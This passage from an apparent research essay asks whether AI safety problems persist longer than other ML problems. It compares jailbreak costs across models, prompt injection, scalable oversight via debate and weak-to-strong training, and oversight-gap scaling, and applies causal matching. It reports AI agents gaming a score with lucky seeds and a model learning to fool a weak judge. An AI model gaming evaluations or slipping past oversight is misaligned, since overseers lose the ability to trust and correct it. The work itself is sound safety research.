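Spam filters, fraud detection and malware detection face opponents who adapt to the defenses. None of the three agendas has a heading for spam or fraud, and malware is a borderline case because the 2021 agenda includes cyberattacks. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2004 on getting spam past a filter, nine years before the discovery that small changes to a picture can fool a deep network. Bill Gates predicted in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years. Email providers still filter it, and banks still employ people to catch fraud.

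These cases show that a problem with an opponent can remain unsolved for decades without being labeled a safety problem. But they come to mind because they lasted, as do the four main unclaimed problems.

Spam filtering also shows that a problem can have an opponent without having a worst-case standard. If a filter stopped 99.9 percent of a billion spam messages, a million would get through, and most people would still call it excellent. The same filter would fail if the standard were that no spam may get through. People judge spam filters by their average performance on the messages spammers actually send, but they often judge jailbreak defences by whether any attack works. Comparing results as they are usually reported would therefore make the safety problem look more persistent even if the defences were equally good.

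The standard is stricter because a single failure can be more serious. An unwanted advertisement wastes a second of its reader's time, and a bank can refund a stolen payment, but one set of working instructions for a biological weapon could lead to a great many deaths. The greater harm doesn't, however, make a failure harder to prevent.

### Whether the definition creates the persistence

One view is that such problems last because of how people define them. If "solved" means that no input can cause a failure, then nearly every complex system fails the standard, including ordinary software and the employees who click on fraudulent links. Such a standard is as uninformative as Yampolskiy's demand for bug-free software.

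The reply is that people do attack deployed systems, and a developer can't stop them by choosing an easier definition of the problem. On this view, the toy version was the artificial one, and a product will face the worst case once enough people want to break it.

The image test is the best evidence for the reply. Its opponent is a fixed program with fixed limits, and success is exactly defined. The best model still misclassifies about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right, after changes a person would hardly notice. Neither an improving attacker nor a vague target can explain these errors, so withstanding even a narrow, unchanging search for failures is hard in itself.

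Scores on a test of compositional generalization would presumably also drop if an opponent could search for a combination of words that the model misunderstands. Low scores on safety problems that involve an opponent therefore don't show that safety problems are harder in general, and problems with and without an opponent need to be compared separately.

### What a successful attack costs

A worst-case score of 100 percent hides all progress short of perfection. The cost of finding a successful attack can show it. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of the first success is

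c ÷ p

At one cent per attempt, a success rate of one in 1,000 gives an expected cost of $10 per success, and a rate of one in a million gives $10,000. The worst-case error is 100 percent in both cases.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains how the non-profit FAR.AI applied this idea to four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI's tools combined publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI reported the results in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

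| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

On Grok, each expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to produce a universal jailbreak, which shows how much a skilled opponent can outperform the average. The last two costs are censored, like the lifetime of a problem that is still open, because a longer search by FAR.AI could have raised the figure or found a jailbreak. FAR.AI tested a basic set of attacks and doesn't certify any of the models as secure. The UK institute's experts also invent new attacks, so the institute's record of breaking everything it tested is compatible with FAR.AI's result.

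The choice of model matters more here than it does for forgetting or long inputs. It makes sense to score those problems by the best system, because a user who needs a reliable reader of long documents can choose it. An attacker, however, will choose the weakest system that can do the job. In the table, a universal jailbreak costs more than $14,200 for the best model and $58 for the weakest.

Attackers also improve. Davies calls the time needed for an attack a "pretty rough metric" and says that his team has developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress. To separate attackers' progress from defenders', a researcher could test both old and new attack tools on both old and new models.

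| | Model from 2024 | Model from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tools from 2024 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Attack tools from 2026 | $5 | $500 |

For an attacker who always uses the latest tools, the cost of breaking a model rises tenfold, from $50 to $500. With either set of tools, the newer model costs 100 times as much to break as the older one. The persistence study needs this same-tools comparison, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs the cost with the latest tools.

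When a test holds the tools fixed, developers can train a model against known attacks and still leave it vulnerable to new ones, as the rise from 11 to 81 percent in CAISI's tests shows. A better frozen test would fix the attacker's skill, budget and access but allow any attack. It would be expensive, because skilled people would have to develop new attacks for every model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has proposed grading jailbreaks instead of counting them. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft framework for cyberattacks that gives each jailbreak four ratings from 0 to 3, for how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The rating for ease of finding could record progress that a worst-case score misses.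 The rating for ability measures the gain over tools attackers already have, so the same jailbreak could get a lower grade in 2028 than in 2026 even if the defences haven't improved. Such a rating may help a team decide what to repair first, but it can't serve as a fixed test for comparing defences over time.

### The problem records

| Field | Small image changes | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Spam |
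|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year named | 2013 | 2023 at the latest | 2022 | 2004 at the latest |
| Label date | 2021 | 2024 at the latest | 2024 at the latest | None in the three agendas |
| Frozen test | RobustBench, CIFAR-10, shifts of up to 8/255 | None; a fixed set of attack tools comes closest | None with a long record; Gray Swan's tracker since December 2026 | None agreed |
| First and latest best scores | 43.21 percent (2020 baseline) to 75.28 | Expert time from 10 minutes to over seven hours, for two systems up to 2025 | 97.7 percent resisted within 15 attacks, December 2026; no earlier score on that test | No comparable scores |
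| What remains | About a fifth of the pictures the best model otherwise gets right | New attacks, weakly defended models and topics | Persistent attackers, attacks designed for one model | Messages that get past filters |
| Outcome | Much reduced | Still open; costlier to attack in the best systems | Above the pass mark at 15 attacks; not settled for more | Not scored; filters keep it manageable |
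| Effort and commercial demand | A decade of research, with no new entries after 2024 | Strong but uneven across companies and topics | Very strong, since agents read untrusted material | Decades of work; very strong demand |
| Opponent | Yes, a fixed program | Yes, people and programs | Yes, people and programs | Yes, people and programs |
| Moving target | No | Yes, unless the attacker's resources stay fixed | Yes, unless the attacker's resources stay fixed | Yes, as spammers adapt |

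## Problems defined relative to the system's own ability

A problem is capability-relative if its definition refers to whatever the current system can do. Unlike spam filtering, which changes because spammers change their messages, such a problem changes when the AI system itself improves, even if nobody attacks it. For example, if a model has to be reliable across its whole context window, the problem reopens each time the window gets larger.

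People can solve every fixed version of such a problem without ever solving the problem itself. For example, if a new AI system comes out every year and people need two years to learn to supervise each one properly, they will eventually supervise every system properly, but never while it is the newest.

The main safety-labelled example is scalable oversight, the task of supervising systems whose work the supervisor can't fully check.

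### Two meanings of scalable oversight

In the 2016 agenda, Amodei and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows how to judge the work but doesn't have time to judge it properly very often. This problem can arise even if the cleaning robot in their example is no better than she is at anything.

Amodei and colleagues also proposed an experiment that could serve as a fixed test. An agent learns a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but sees its reward in only a random 10 percent of its attempts. The experiment tests whether it learns nearly as fast as an agent that always sees the reward. Amodei and colleagues thought success quite likely. Developers of chat models now do something similar. They collect a limited number of human ratings, train a second model to predict such ratings, and use its predictions as the reward.

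Later definitions are about the supervisor's ability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that refers to "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give a definition that refers to systems more intelligent than humans and cite the 2016 agenda as one of their sources for it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also attributes a definition based on ability to the agenda.

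Anyone who relied on these citations would date the newer problem to 2016, six years too early. The shortage of time and the shortage of ability need separate entries.

### Debate, critique and weak-to-strong training

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally able AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone will recognise it when the opponent points it out. In critique, a model looks for errors in another model's answer without having to defend a rival one. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels, with the aim of outperforming it. The weak model in these experiments stands in for people and the strong one for systems much smarter than people, as Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* explains.

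Carro and colleagues tested debate on human judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, slightly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. It didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer. Groups of judges with weighted votes did best, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

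Critique may help a weak judge only when the critic is more able than the judge, a condition that may be hard to meet. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weak models judge whether a stronger model had solved a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but if the pattern holds, the judge has to rely on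 a critic more able than itself. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a core gap in the research is that nobody has verified whether AI overseers are themselves aligned.

Debate can also supply the reward during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell as it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The critic needed a word limit, because without the limit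 it learned to win almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the answer was wrong.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report the largest gain. They measured weak-to-strong training by

gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is what the strong student scores after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, training has recovered 0.5 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods on a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 0.23. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. The agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, and they sometimes gamed the score by picking lucky random seeds, so the figure may be too high. The best method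 did carry over to separate sets of mathematics and programming questions.

All of these studies used one supervisor, or a few, and a particular system to supervise. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens as the difference in ability grows. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it, and gave both sides ratings like those of chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

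1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O) ÷ 400))

where O is the overseer's rating in that game and S is its opponent's. From the ratings, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, if overseers of increasing ability could each supervise the next. The estimate was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 for the party game Mafia, 10.0 for finding malicious code and 9.4 for a simulated escape. A judge who guesses also wins half of all debates. Success generally fell as the gap widened.

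### Eightfold growth on both sides

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of task the best models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, which is about eightfold growth a year. Suppose the longest task people can check also grows eightfold a year, and a model's tasks are spread evenly over all lengths up to its limit. The starting values are invented, and task length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

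| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task the current model can do | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Longest task people can check | 4 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours |
| Share of the current model's tasks left unchecked | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of the first model's tasks left unchecked | 75% | 0% | 0% |

After eight months, people can check everything the first model does. After two years, oversight is 64 times better, but three-quarters of the current model's tasks still go unchecked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the oversight needed minus the oversight achieved. If we use task length as a measure of both, that gap grows from 12 hours to 768 over the two years. The same work therefore counts as a solution, no progress or a steep decline, depending on the scoring rule.

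A problem defined relative to a system's own ability may not last, because checking could improve faster than ability. If checking grew sixteenfold a year while ability grew eightfold, the unchecked share would fall to half after one year and to nothing after two. If checking grew only fourfold, the share would rise to about 94 percent in two years. Engels and colleagues found both tendencies in their games. In debate, judges improved with general ability but debaters hardly did, so equal gains on both sides would favour the judge. With malicious code, ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because more capable attackers wrote working code more often.

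In theory, debate could let checking keep up easily. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For a problem that a circuit of s elementary operations can solve, the number is at most

log₂(s) + 3

so a problem eight times as large adds only three bits to the limit. But this is a result about ideal debates. It doesn't cover a human judge who misreads the decisive step, and the judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were often wrong after reading a whole debate.

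Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had increased while human review comments per line had fallen. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, recalling that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". This is the same problem as in 2016, when the concern was a supervisor who could judge the work but didn't have the time.

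Sampling is a partial answer. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors pick random pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people would fail on a quarter of all pieces, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, however many pieces there are. If they would fail on one in 20, the same chance takes 90 audits. This makes sampling a good way to discover that a team no longer understands its own work, though it would probably miss a single dangerous change among thousands.

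### The AI effect

People who work on AI have long complained that once a machine can do something, such as play chess, others stop seeing it as a sign of intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit, now called the AI effect, in her book *Machines Who Think*. Under this habit, the standard for "real" intelligence rises with each advance and AI never meets it, much as oversight is never solved because there is always a newer model to oversee.

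The comparison between the AI effect and oversight fails because their targets move for different reasons. In the AI effect, people choose to change the standard after seeing a machine meet it, though a chess program, for example, still plays as well as before. In oversight, the standard can stay the same, which is that people can check whatever system is in use, but it becomes harder to meet when developers replace the system. A method that works only on a retired model has also lost most of its practical value.

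The AI effect is a closer match for the change in the definition of scalable oversight between 2016 and 2022, and for the harder tests that replaced SCAN, because in both cases researchers changed the standard themselves.

### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge with a fixed set of questions, and the target stays the same as models improve. But more able models answer more of the questions correctly unless developers suppress the knowledge, so they start further from the target.

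Suppose a method removes three-quarters of a model's hazardous knowledge. A model that could answer 40 percent of the questions on a test of that knowledge would answer 10 percent afterwards, and a later model that could answer 80 percent would still answer 20 percent. The method works equally well both times, but the second model keeps twice as much hazardous knowledge. Getting it down to 10 percent would require a method that removes seven-eighths. A researcher who recorded only the final scores would conclude that the field was getting worse at removing hazardous knowledge.

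Still, this problem has a limit that oversight lacks. A model can know at most all of the answers, and the facts behind a particular weapon don't change when models improve. If developers could keep those facts out of a model altogether, they would have solved the fixed problem permanently. But a more capable model might work out some of what its training left out, so developers would still have to test each new model.

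### Artefact or real problem

One view is that capability-relative problems last only because of how people define them. More powerful cars need better brakes, but people don't usually say that engineers have failed to solve braking for a century. It would look that way if engineers always compared last year's brakes with this year's engine. On this view, people can't judge how hard scalable oversight is from how long it has been open unless they hold the system and the supervisor constant.

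The opposing view is that the gap at the frontier is the real problem, because companies use their newest models rather than the ones they have learned to supervise. Bodkin and colleagues point out that laboratories rely on new models internally before release, and that some recent incidents involved models the public never had. According to figures they cite, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that a person supervises and approves the result but need not understand it. They know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using debate or a similar method in production. The Singapore Consensus adds that such methods might not scale to superhuman systems.

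Ren and colleagues list arguments for and against work on scalable oversight, all of which they consider dubious. One is that developers will need better-than-human feedback to train very capable systems, which would make oversight a late stage of ordinary capability research. If so, oversight will get plenty of money and effort, and checking might then improve as fast as the systems' abilities. But the share of work that goes unchecked would stay the same, as the eightfold example shows.

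A company deciding whether to release a frontier model should care about the gap between the model's abilities and our ability to oversee it. But a persistent gap is poor evidence that oversight is unusually hard, because the gap can remain whether oversight is improving rapidly or not at all.

### Today's methods on yesterday's models

To find out which of these has happened, a researcher can test today's oversight methods on an older model. She might take a model from 2023 and choose tasks that have known answers and that the model does better than her judges. Two groups of equally skilled judges then assess the model's work, one using oversight methods from 2023 and the other using today's, and she records how many wrong answers each group accepts.

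If today's methods catch nearly all of the errors, people have solved the 2023 version of the problem, and progress on oversight seems to have stalled only because the models have improved. If the methods still miss many errors, oversight is hard even when the models don't change, as defence against small changes to images has turned out to be.

Debate and critique both use other models as helpers. A critic from 2026 would find many of the 2023 model's mistakes simply because it is far more able, and nobody doubts that a stronger system can supervise a weaker one. In the main run, every helper should therefore be no more able than the model it checks. The researcher can repeat the test with current helpers to see how much of any improvement comes from better models and how much from better methods.

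Nobody seems to have run this test. The nearest evidence is Wen and colleagues' work, and it is mixed. With the two Qwen models fixed, agents took five days to almost close a gap that experts had failed to close in a week of tuning. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, performance improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. The same method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small models. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the larger model's judgements badly, but they also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on. If that is generally true, each new system will need new work, and the moving target is not just an artefact of how the problem is defined.

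### The problem records

Human judges make a workable fixed test if the debaters and statements stay the same. Debate closed about 30 percent of the gap between the judges' unaided accuracy and the 95 percent pass mark, and weighted voting closed about 40 percent, neither of which is enough to count as "much reduced".

| Field | Too little time to check | Systems abler than the supervisor | Hazardous knowledge |
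|---|---|---|---|
| Year named | 2016 at the latest | 2022 at the latest | 2024 at the latest |
| Label date | 2016 | 2022 at the latest | 2024 at the latest |
| Frozen test | Proposed in 2016, with rewards visible in 10 percent of attempts; no agreed version | None agreed; fixed debates with human judges and a fixed pair of Qwen models come closest | WMDP |
| First and latest best scores | No comparable scores | Human judges: 41.3 percent unaided, 57.6 with debate; 45.8 to 65.3 with weighted voting. Qwen pair: 0.23 to 0.97 of the gap | No comparable scores |
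| What remains | More output than people can review | Judges who accept wrong answers, methods that may not transfer to larger models | Removing knowledge instead of hiding it |
| Outcome | Not scored; partly worked around by predicting human ratings | Still open for human judges; above the pass mark for the Qwen pair, but unconfirmed | Not scored |
| Effort and commercial demand | Strong demand, since developers need feedback for training | Research on debate since 2018; no documented use in production | Customers have little reason to pay for it |
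| Opponent | No | Possibly the supervised system itself | Not in the test, though people may try to extract what a model hides |
| Moving target | No, if the amount of work stays fixed | Yes, unless both the system and the supervisor stay fixed | No, but abler models start further from it |

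## Matching the problems and comparing the rates

One problem can outlast another because it is older, because fewer people worked on it or because its test is harder to pass. To find out whether safety makes a difference, a researcher has to compare problems that are alike in these respects. In a study of 60 benchmarks, for example, Akhtar and colleagues found that English-only benchmarks had saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they concluded that age largely explained the gap. The multilingual benchmarks were 33 months old on average, compared with 49 months for the English-only ones.

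### Six features to match on

| Feature | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Years since the date of the list, with years since naming as a check | Some problems were already old when they joined a list |
| Research effort | Papers per year, from the same search method for both lists | Companies don't publish all their work |
| Commercial demand | Share of developers' model reports that give a score for the problem | Companies may leave out poor scores |
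| Type of test | Whether a test rewards right answers or records what a model tends to do | One problem can have tests of both types |
| Opponent | Whether somebody chooses inputs to make the system fail | A tester could add an opponent to nearly any problem |
| Moving target | Whether the pass mark depends on the ability of the current system | Some targets move only in part |

Splitting each of the six features into two values gives 64 possible combinations, far more than the number of problems on either list, so exact matching on all six is impossible. The researcher should match on the two or three features most likely to affect persistence and report how each pair differs on the others.

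### Effort and commercial demand

If safety problems last longer, neglect could be the reason. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks English-language research worldwide, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that safety makes up about 2 percent of AI research, or roughly 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. Safety research grew about fourfold in that time, but the rest of AI research grew too. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI between 2019 and 2024, about 10 percent of all AI research.

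The 2 percent covers a whole field, so it doesn't show how much work any one problem received. It also depends on ETO's broad definition of safety research, which includes work on robustness, explainability, bias, distribution shift and generalization, but usually not a new network design that needs less training data. Much of the work on compositional generalization could therefore count as safety research, while most work on sample efficiency would not. A researcher who used ETO's total to measure effort on her safety list would also be counting work on problems from her comparison list.

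Counts by topic are more useful. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences into over 300 topics. Long-context modelling and preference alignment, which trains models on human preferences, each passed 200 papers a year by 2025. Long-context modelling is close to an unclaimed problem, and preference alignment is close to several safety-labelled ones, so by then each list included at least one problem that was not neglected.

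Other topics differ far more. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 975 papers on reinforcement learning at a single conference, NeurIPS, between 2017 and 2025. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts do, reached 100 papers in 2025 across the five conferences they studied. For ICLR, another large conference, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) lists 654 papers in 2024 on reinforcement learning and 375 on transfer, meta and lifelong learning, the area that includes forgetting. All of these topics are broader than the problems on the two lists, so the researcher would still need to search for each problem separately.

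Paper counts also miss much of the work on problems that customers will pay to have solved. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorts publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by topic. A commenter objected that these companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, though many still publish safety work. If so, paper counts understate the work on handling long inputs more than the work on reward hacking. A safety problem and a non-safety problem with equal paper counts would then be a poor match, because the non-safety problem would have received more work.

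To measure demand, the researcher could use developers' reports. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 of them and found 190 benchmarks. After they controlled for a benchmark's age, neither how often it appeared in such reports nor how many citations it had was significantly related to saturation. This is some evidence that attention matters less to saturation than time does.

The researcher could also measure persistence in papers instead of years. Suppose problem A gets 20 papers a year and is still open after ten years, while problem B gets 200 a year and is solved after two. A has lasted five times as long as B, but it has had only 200 papers and B needed 400, so A's age is poor evidence that it is harder.

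### Five pairs of problems

| Safety-labelled problem | Unclaimed problem | What they share | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Sample efficiency in Atari games | Reinforcement learning, named by 2016, no outside opponent | Earlier effort, moving target, age of the tests |
| Failure under changed conditions | Compositional generalization | Inputs unlike the training data, long histories, no opponent | A new combination is itself a changed condition |
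| False statements | Reasoning across long inputs | Fixed questions with right answers, strong demand | Three years' difference in age; long inputs also lead to false statements |
| Systems abler than their supervisor | Finding a passage as context windows grow | A target that can move with the system | A tester can fix the input length more easily than the gap in ability |
| Jailbreaks | Spam | Opponents who adapt | Worst-case and average standards, 19 years' difference in age |

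The problems in the first pair are the closest in age, since both come from 2016 lists. The Atari problem has been much reduced while reward hacking is still open, but a difference in difficulty is only one possible reason. In 2016 there was little research on reward hacking, while a large field already studied sample efficiency. More capable models also find more shortcuts, whereas the Atari games stay the same.

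Only matched pairs with different outcomes provide evidence that the rates differ. If a problem counts as persisting only when its outcome is "still open", the safety problem persisted and its partner didn't in the first, third and fourth pairs. Both problems in the second pair are still open, and spam has no score. If each member of a pair were equally likely to be the one that persisted, the chance that it would be the safety problem in all three pairs would be one in eight. That chance would fall below 5 percent only with at least five such pairs, with the safety problem persisting in every one.

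### All the records together

The next table puts the problem records side by side. Each year is the latest that the problem could have been named. Where a record gives two outcomes, the table uses the less favourable one. The last column marks judgements that another careful scorer could make differently.

| Problem | Year named | Label date | Opponent or moving target | Outcome | Another defensible judgement |
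|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 2016 | 2016 | In part | Still open | None |
| Reward hacking | 2016 | 2016 | In part | Still open | Worked around, for known weaknesses |
| Unsafe exploration | Before 2016 | 2016 | In part | Worked around | Not scored, because large models have no test |
| Changed conditions | Before 2016 | 2016 | No | Still open | Much reduced, for natural shifts |
| False statements | 2021 | 2021 | No | Still open | None |
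| Sycophancy | 2022 | 2022 | No | Much reduced | Still open, if approval of users' conduct counts |
| Small image changes | 2013 | 2021 | Yes | Much reduced | Still open, if a better attack lowers the top score by 7 points |
| Jailbreaks | 2023 | 2024 | Yes | Still open | None |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | 2024 | Yes | Still open | Solved, within 15 attacks |
| Systems abler than the supervisor | 2022 | 2022 | Yes | Still open | Solved, for one pair of small models |
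| Too little time to check | 2016 | 2016 | No | Not scored | Worked around, by predicting human ratings |
| Hazardous knowledge | 2024 | 2024 | No | Not scored | None |
| Losing old skills | 1989 | 2026 | No | Much reduced | Belongs on the safety list |
| Learning throughout use | 1994 | None | No | Still open | None |
| Pretraining on little text | 2018 | None | No | Still open | Worked around, with more text |
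| Atari games | 2016 | None | No | Much reduced | Solved, if the median game decides |
| Learning from the prompt | 2016 | None | No | Much reduced | Solved, with preserved reasoning |
| SCAN, "jump" | 1988 | None | No | Solved | Much reduced, until confirmed on unseen tasks |
| SCAN, length | 1988 | None | No | Worked around | Solved, if a current model passes without help |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1988 | None | No | Much reduced | Solved, if outsiders confirm the score |
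| Composition in general | 1988 | None | No | Still open | Leave out, as it overlaps with the three above |
| Finding one passage | 2023 | None | No | Solved | Much reduced, until confirmed on unseen tasks |
| Matching by meaning | 2025 | None | No | Still open in 2025 | Unknown for current models |
| Reasoning across long inputs | 2024 | None | No | Much reduced | None |
| Spam | 2004 | None | Yes | Not scored | None |

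Losing old skills stays on the unclaimed list because it had not appeared in any safety agenda by 2024. This leaves 10 safety-labelled problems and 12 unclaimed ones with scores.

| What ends a problem | Safety-labelled problems that persist | Unclaimed problems that persist |
|---|---|---|
| Only "solved" | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| "Solved", "much reduced" or "worked around" | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

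Safety problems persist more often by both rules, but we can't answer the main question from these rates. The problems have been open for between about one and 38 years, so the rates don't measure what share of problems persist after a fixed time. The main unclaimed problems are also well known partly because they lasted, which probably raises their persistence rate.

The scoring rule may also raise the safety rate, because "much reduced" requires an earlier score to compare with. Side effects and reward hacking each have only one set of test scores, both from 2026, so the rule could not count any earlier progress on them. Matching by meaning is the only unclaimed problem that also has just one set of scores.

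### An example with two groups

Suppose that 6 of 10 safety problems persist, compared with 4 of 12 others. These numbers are invented. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. It keeps the 22 outcomes as they are and assigns the safety label at random to ten of the problems. There are 646,646 ways to do this, and in 133,441 of them at least six of the ten persistent problems get the label. The one-sided p-value, which counts only gaps in that direction, is

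p = 133,441 ÷ 646,646 ≈ 0.21

So a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the label had nothing to do with persistence. Now suppose the researcher separates the problems that have an opponent or a moving target from the rest.

| | Safety-labelled problems that persist | Others that persist |
|---|---|---|
| With an opponent or moving target | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
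| Without either | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Within each group, safety problems and other problems have equal rates. The overall gap of 27 points exists because half of the safety problems have an opponent or moving target, compared with a sixth of the others. Once the researcher knows whether a problem has one of these features, knowing whether it is a safety problem doesn't improve her prediction.

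With so few problems, however, equal rates are weak evidence that the two kinds of problem persist equally often. Finding that two out of two problems persist is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 22 percent, so the two kinds could differ considerably even though their rates in the table are equal.

The real records don't allow the same comparison. Four of the scored safety problems clearly have an opponent or moving target, but none of the 12 unclaimed ones does when its test stays fixed. Spam could supply the missing case, but it has no score. Among the problems without a clear opponent or moving target, 4 of 6 safety problems are still open, compared with 4 of 12 unclaimed ones. This 33-point difference is nearly as large as the overall difference of 37 points, which would count against the definition explanation if there were more problems in each group. But three of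 the six safety problems have a target that moves in part. Without them, 2 of 3 are still open, and scoring changed conditions as "much reduced" would make that 1 of 3, the same rate as the unclaimed problems.

### When matching removes the effect

The main objection to separating the problems this way is that opponents and moving targets may be part of what makes safety hard. People attack AI systems because those systems can do dangerous things, and oversight becomes harder because AI systems keep improving. A researcher who compares only problems with equally determined opponents may therefore remove part of the difficulty she wanted to measure.

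A mediator is a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, warn that controlling for a mediator "will block the very effect we want to estimate." For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, which raises the risk of death. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* explains that studies controlling for diabetes therefore underestimate the total danger of obesity. It cites a review that found possible overadjustment of this sort in 34 of 97 studies.

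*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the whole effect passes through one mediator, the estimate adjusted for that mediator is exactly zero. A researcher could therefore get the results in the invented table either because safety problems are harder only through having opponents and moving targets, or because people simply tend to give the safety label to problems that already have those features.

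Dates can help to separate these two possibilities for the label. Researchers were studying opponents who alter images in 2013, eight years before a safety agenda gave the problem its own heading. If the presence of an opponent is a reason for applying the label, it contributes to both the label and the problem's persistence, and Cinelli and colleagues show that a researcher should control for such common causes. But people who say that safety is hard usually mean the underlying problems, whatever they are called, so the opponent may still be part of the difficulty they are describing.

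A researcher asking whether safety problems tend to last longer should not adjust for opponents and moving targets. Adjusting for both is necessary to tell whether anything else about safety makes its problems last. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls the adjusted quantity a controlled direct effect and notes that it is often relevant to study. Researchers should report both the adjusted and unadjusted results, since they answer different questions.

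Research effort can also be a mediator, because a safety label may attract money and people who help to solve the problem. If this extra effort gets safety problems solved sooner while something else delays them, a comparison at equal effort will show a larger gap than the raw data. Smit and colleagues simulated a similar case in which education raised the risk of breast cancer by some routes and lowered it by reducing smoking. The total effect was 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13.

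The larger gap would be the relevant one for judging difficulty, because a hard problem can be solved early if enough people work on it. The raw gap is better for predicting how long safety problems will remain unsolved under current funding. The researcher can measure effort before the label date to correct for earlier neglect, and effort after it to see how much difference the label itself made.

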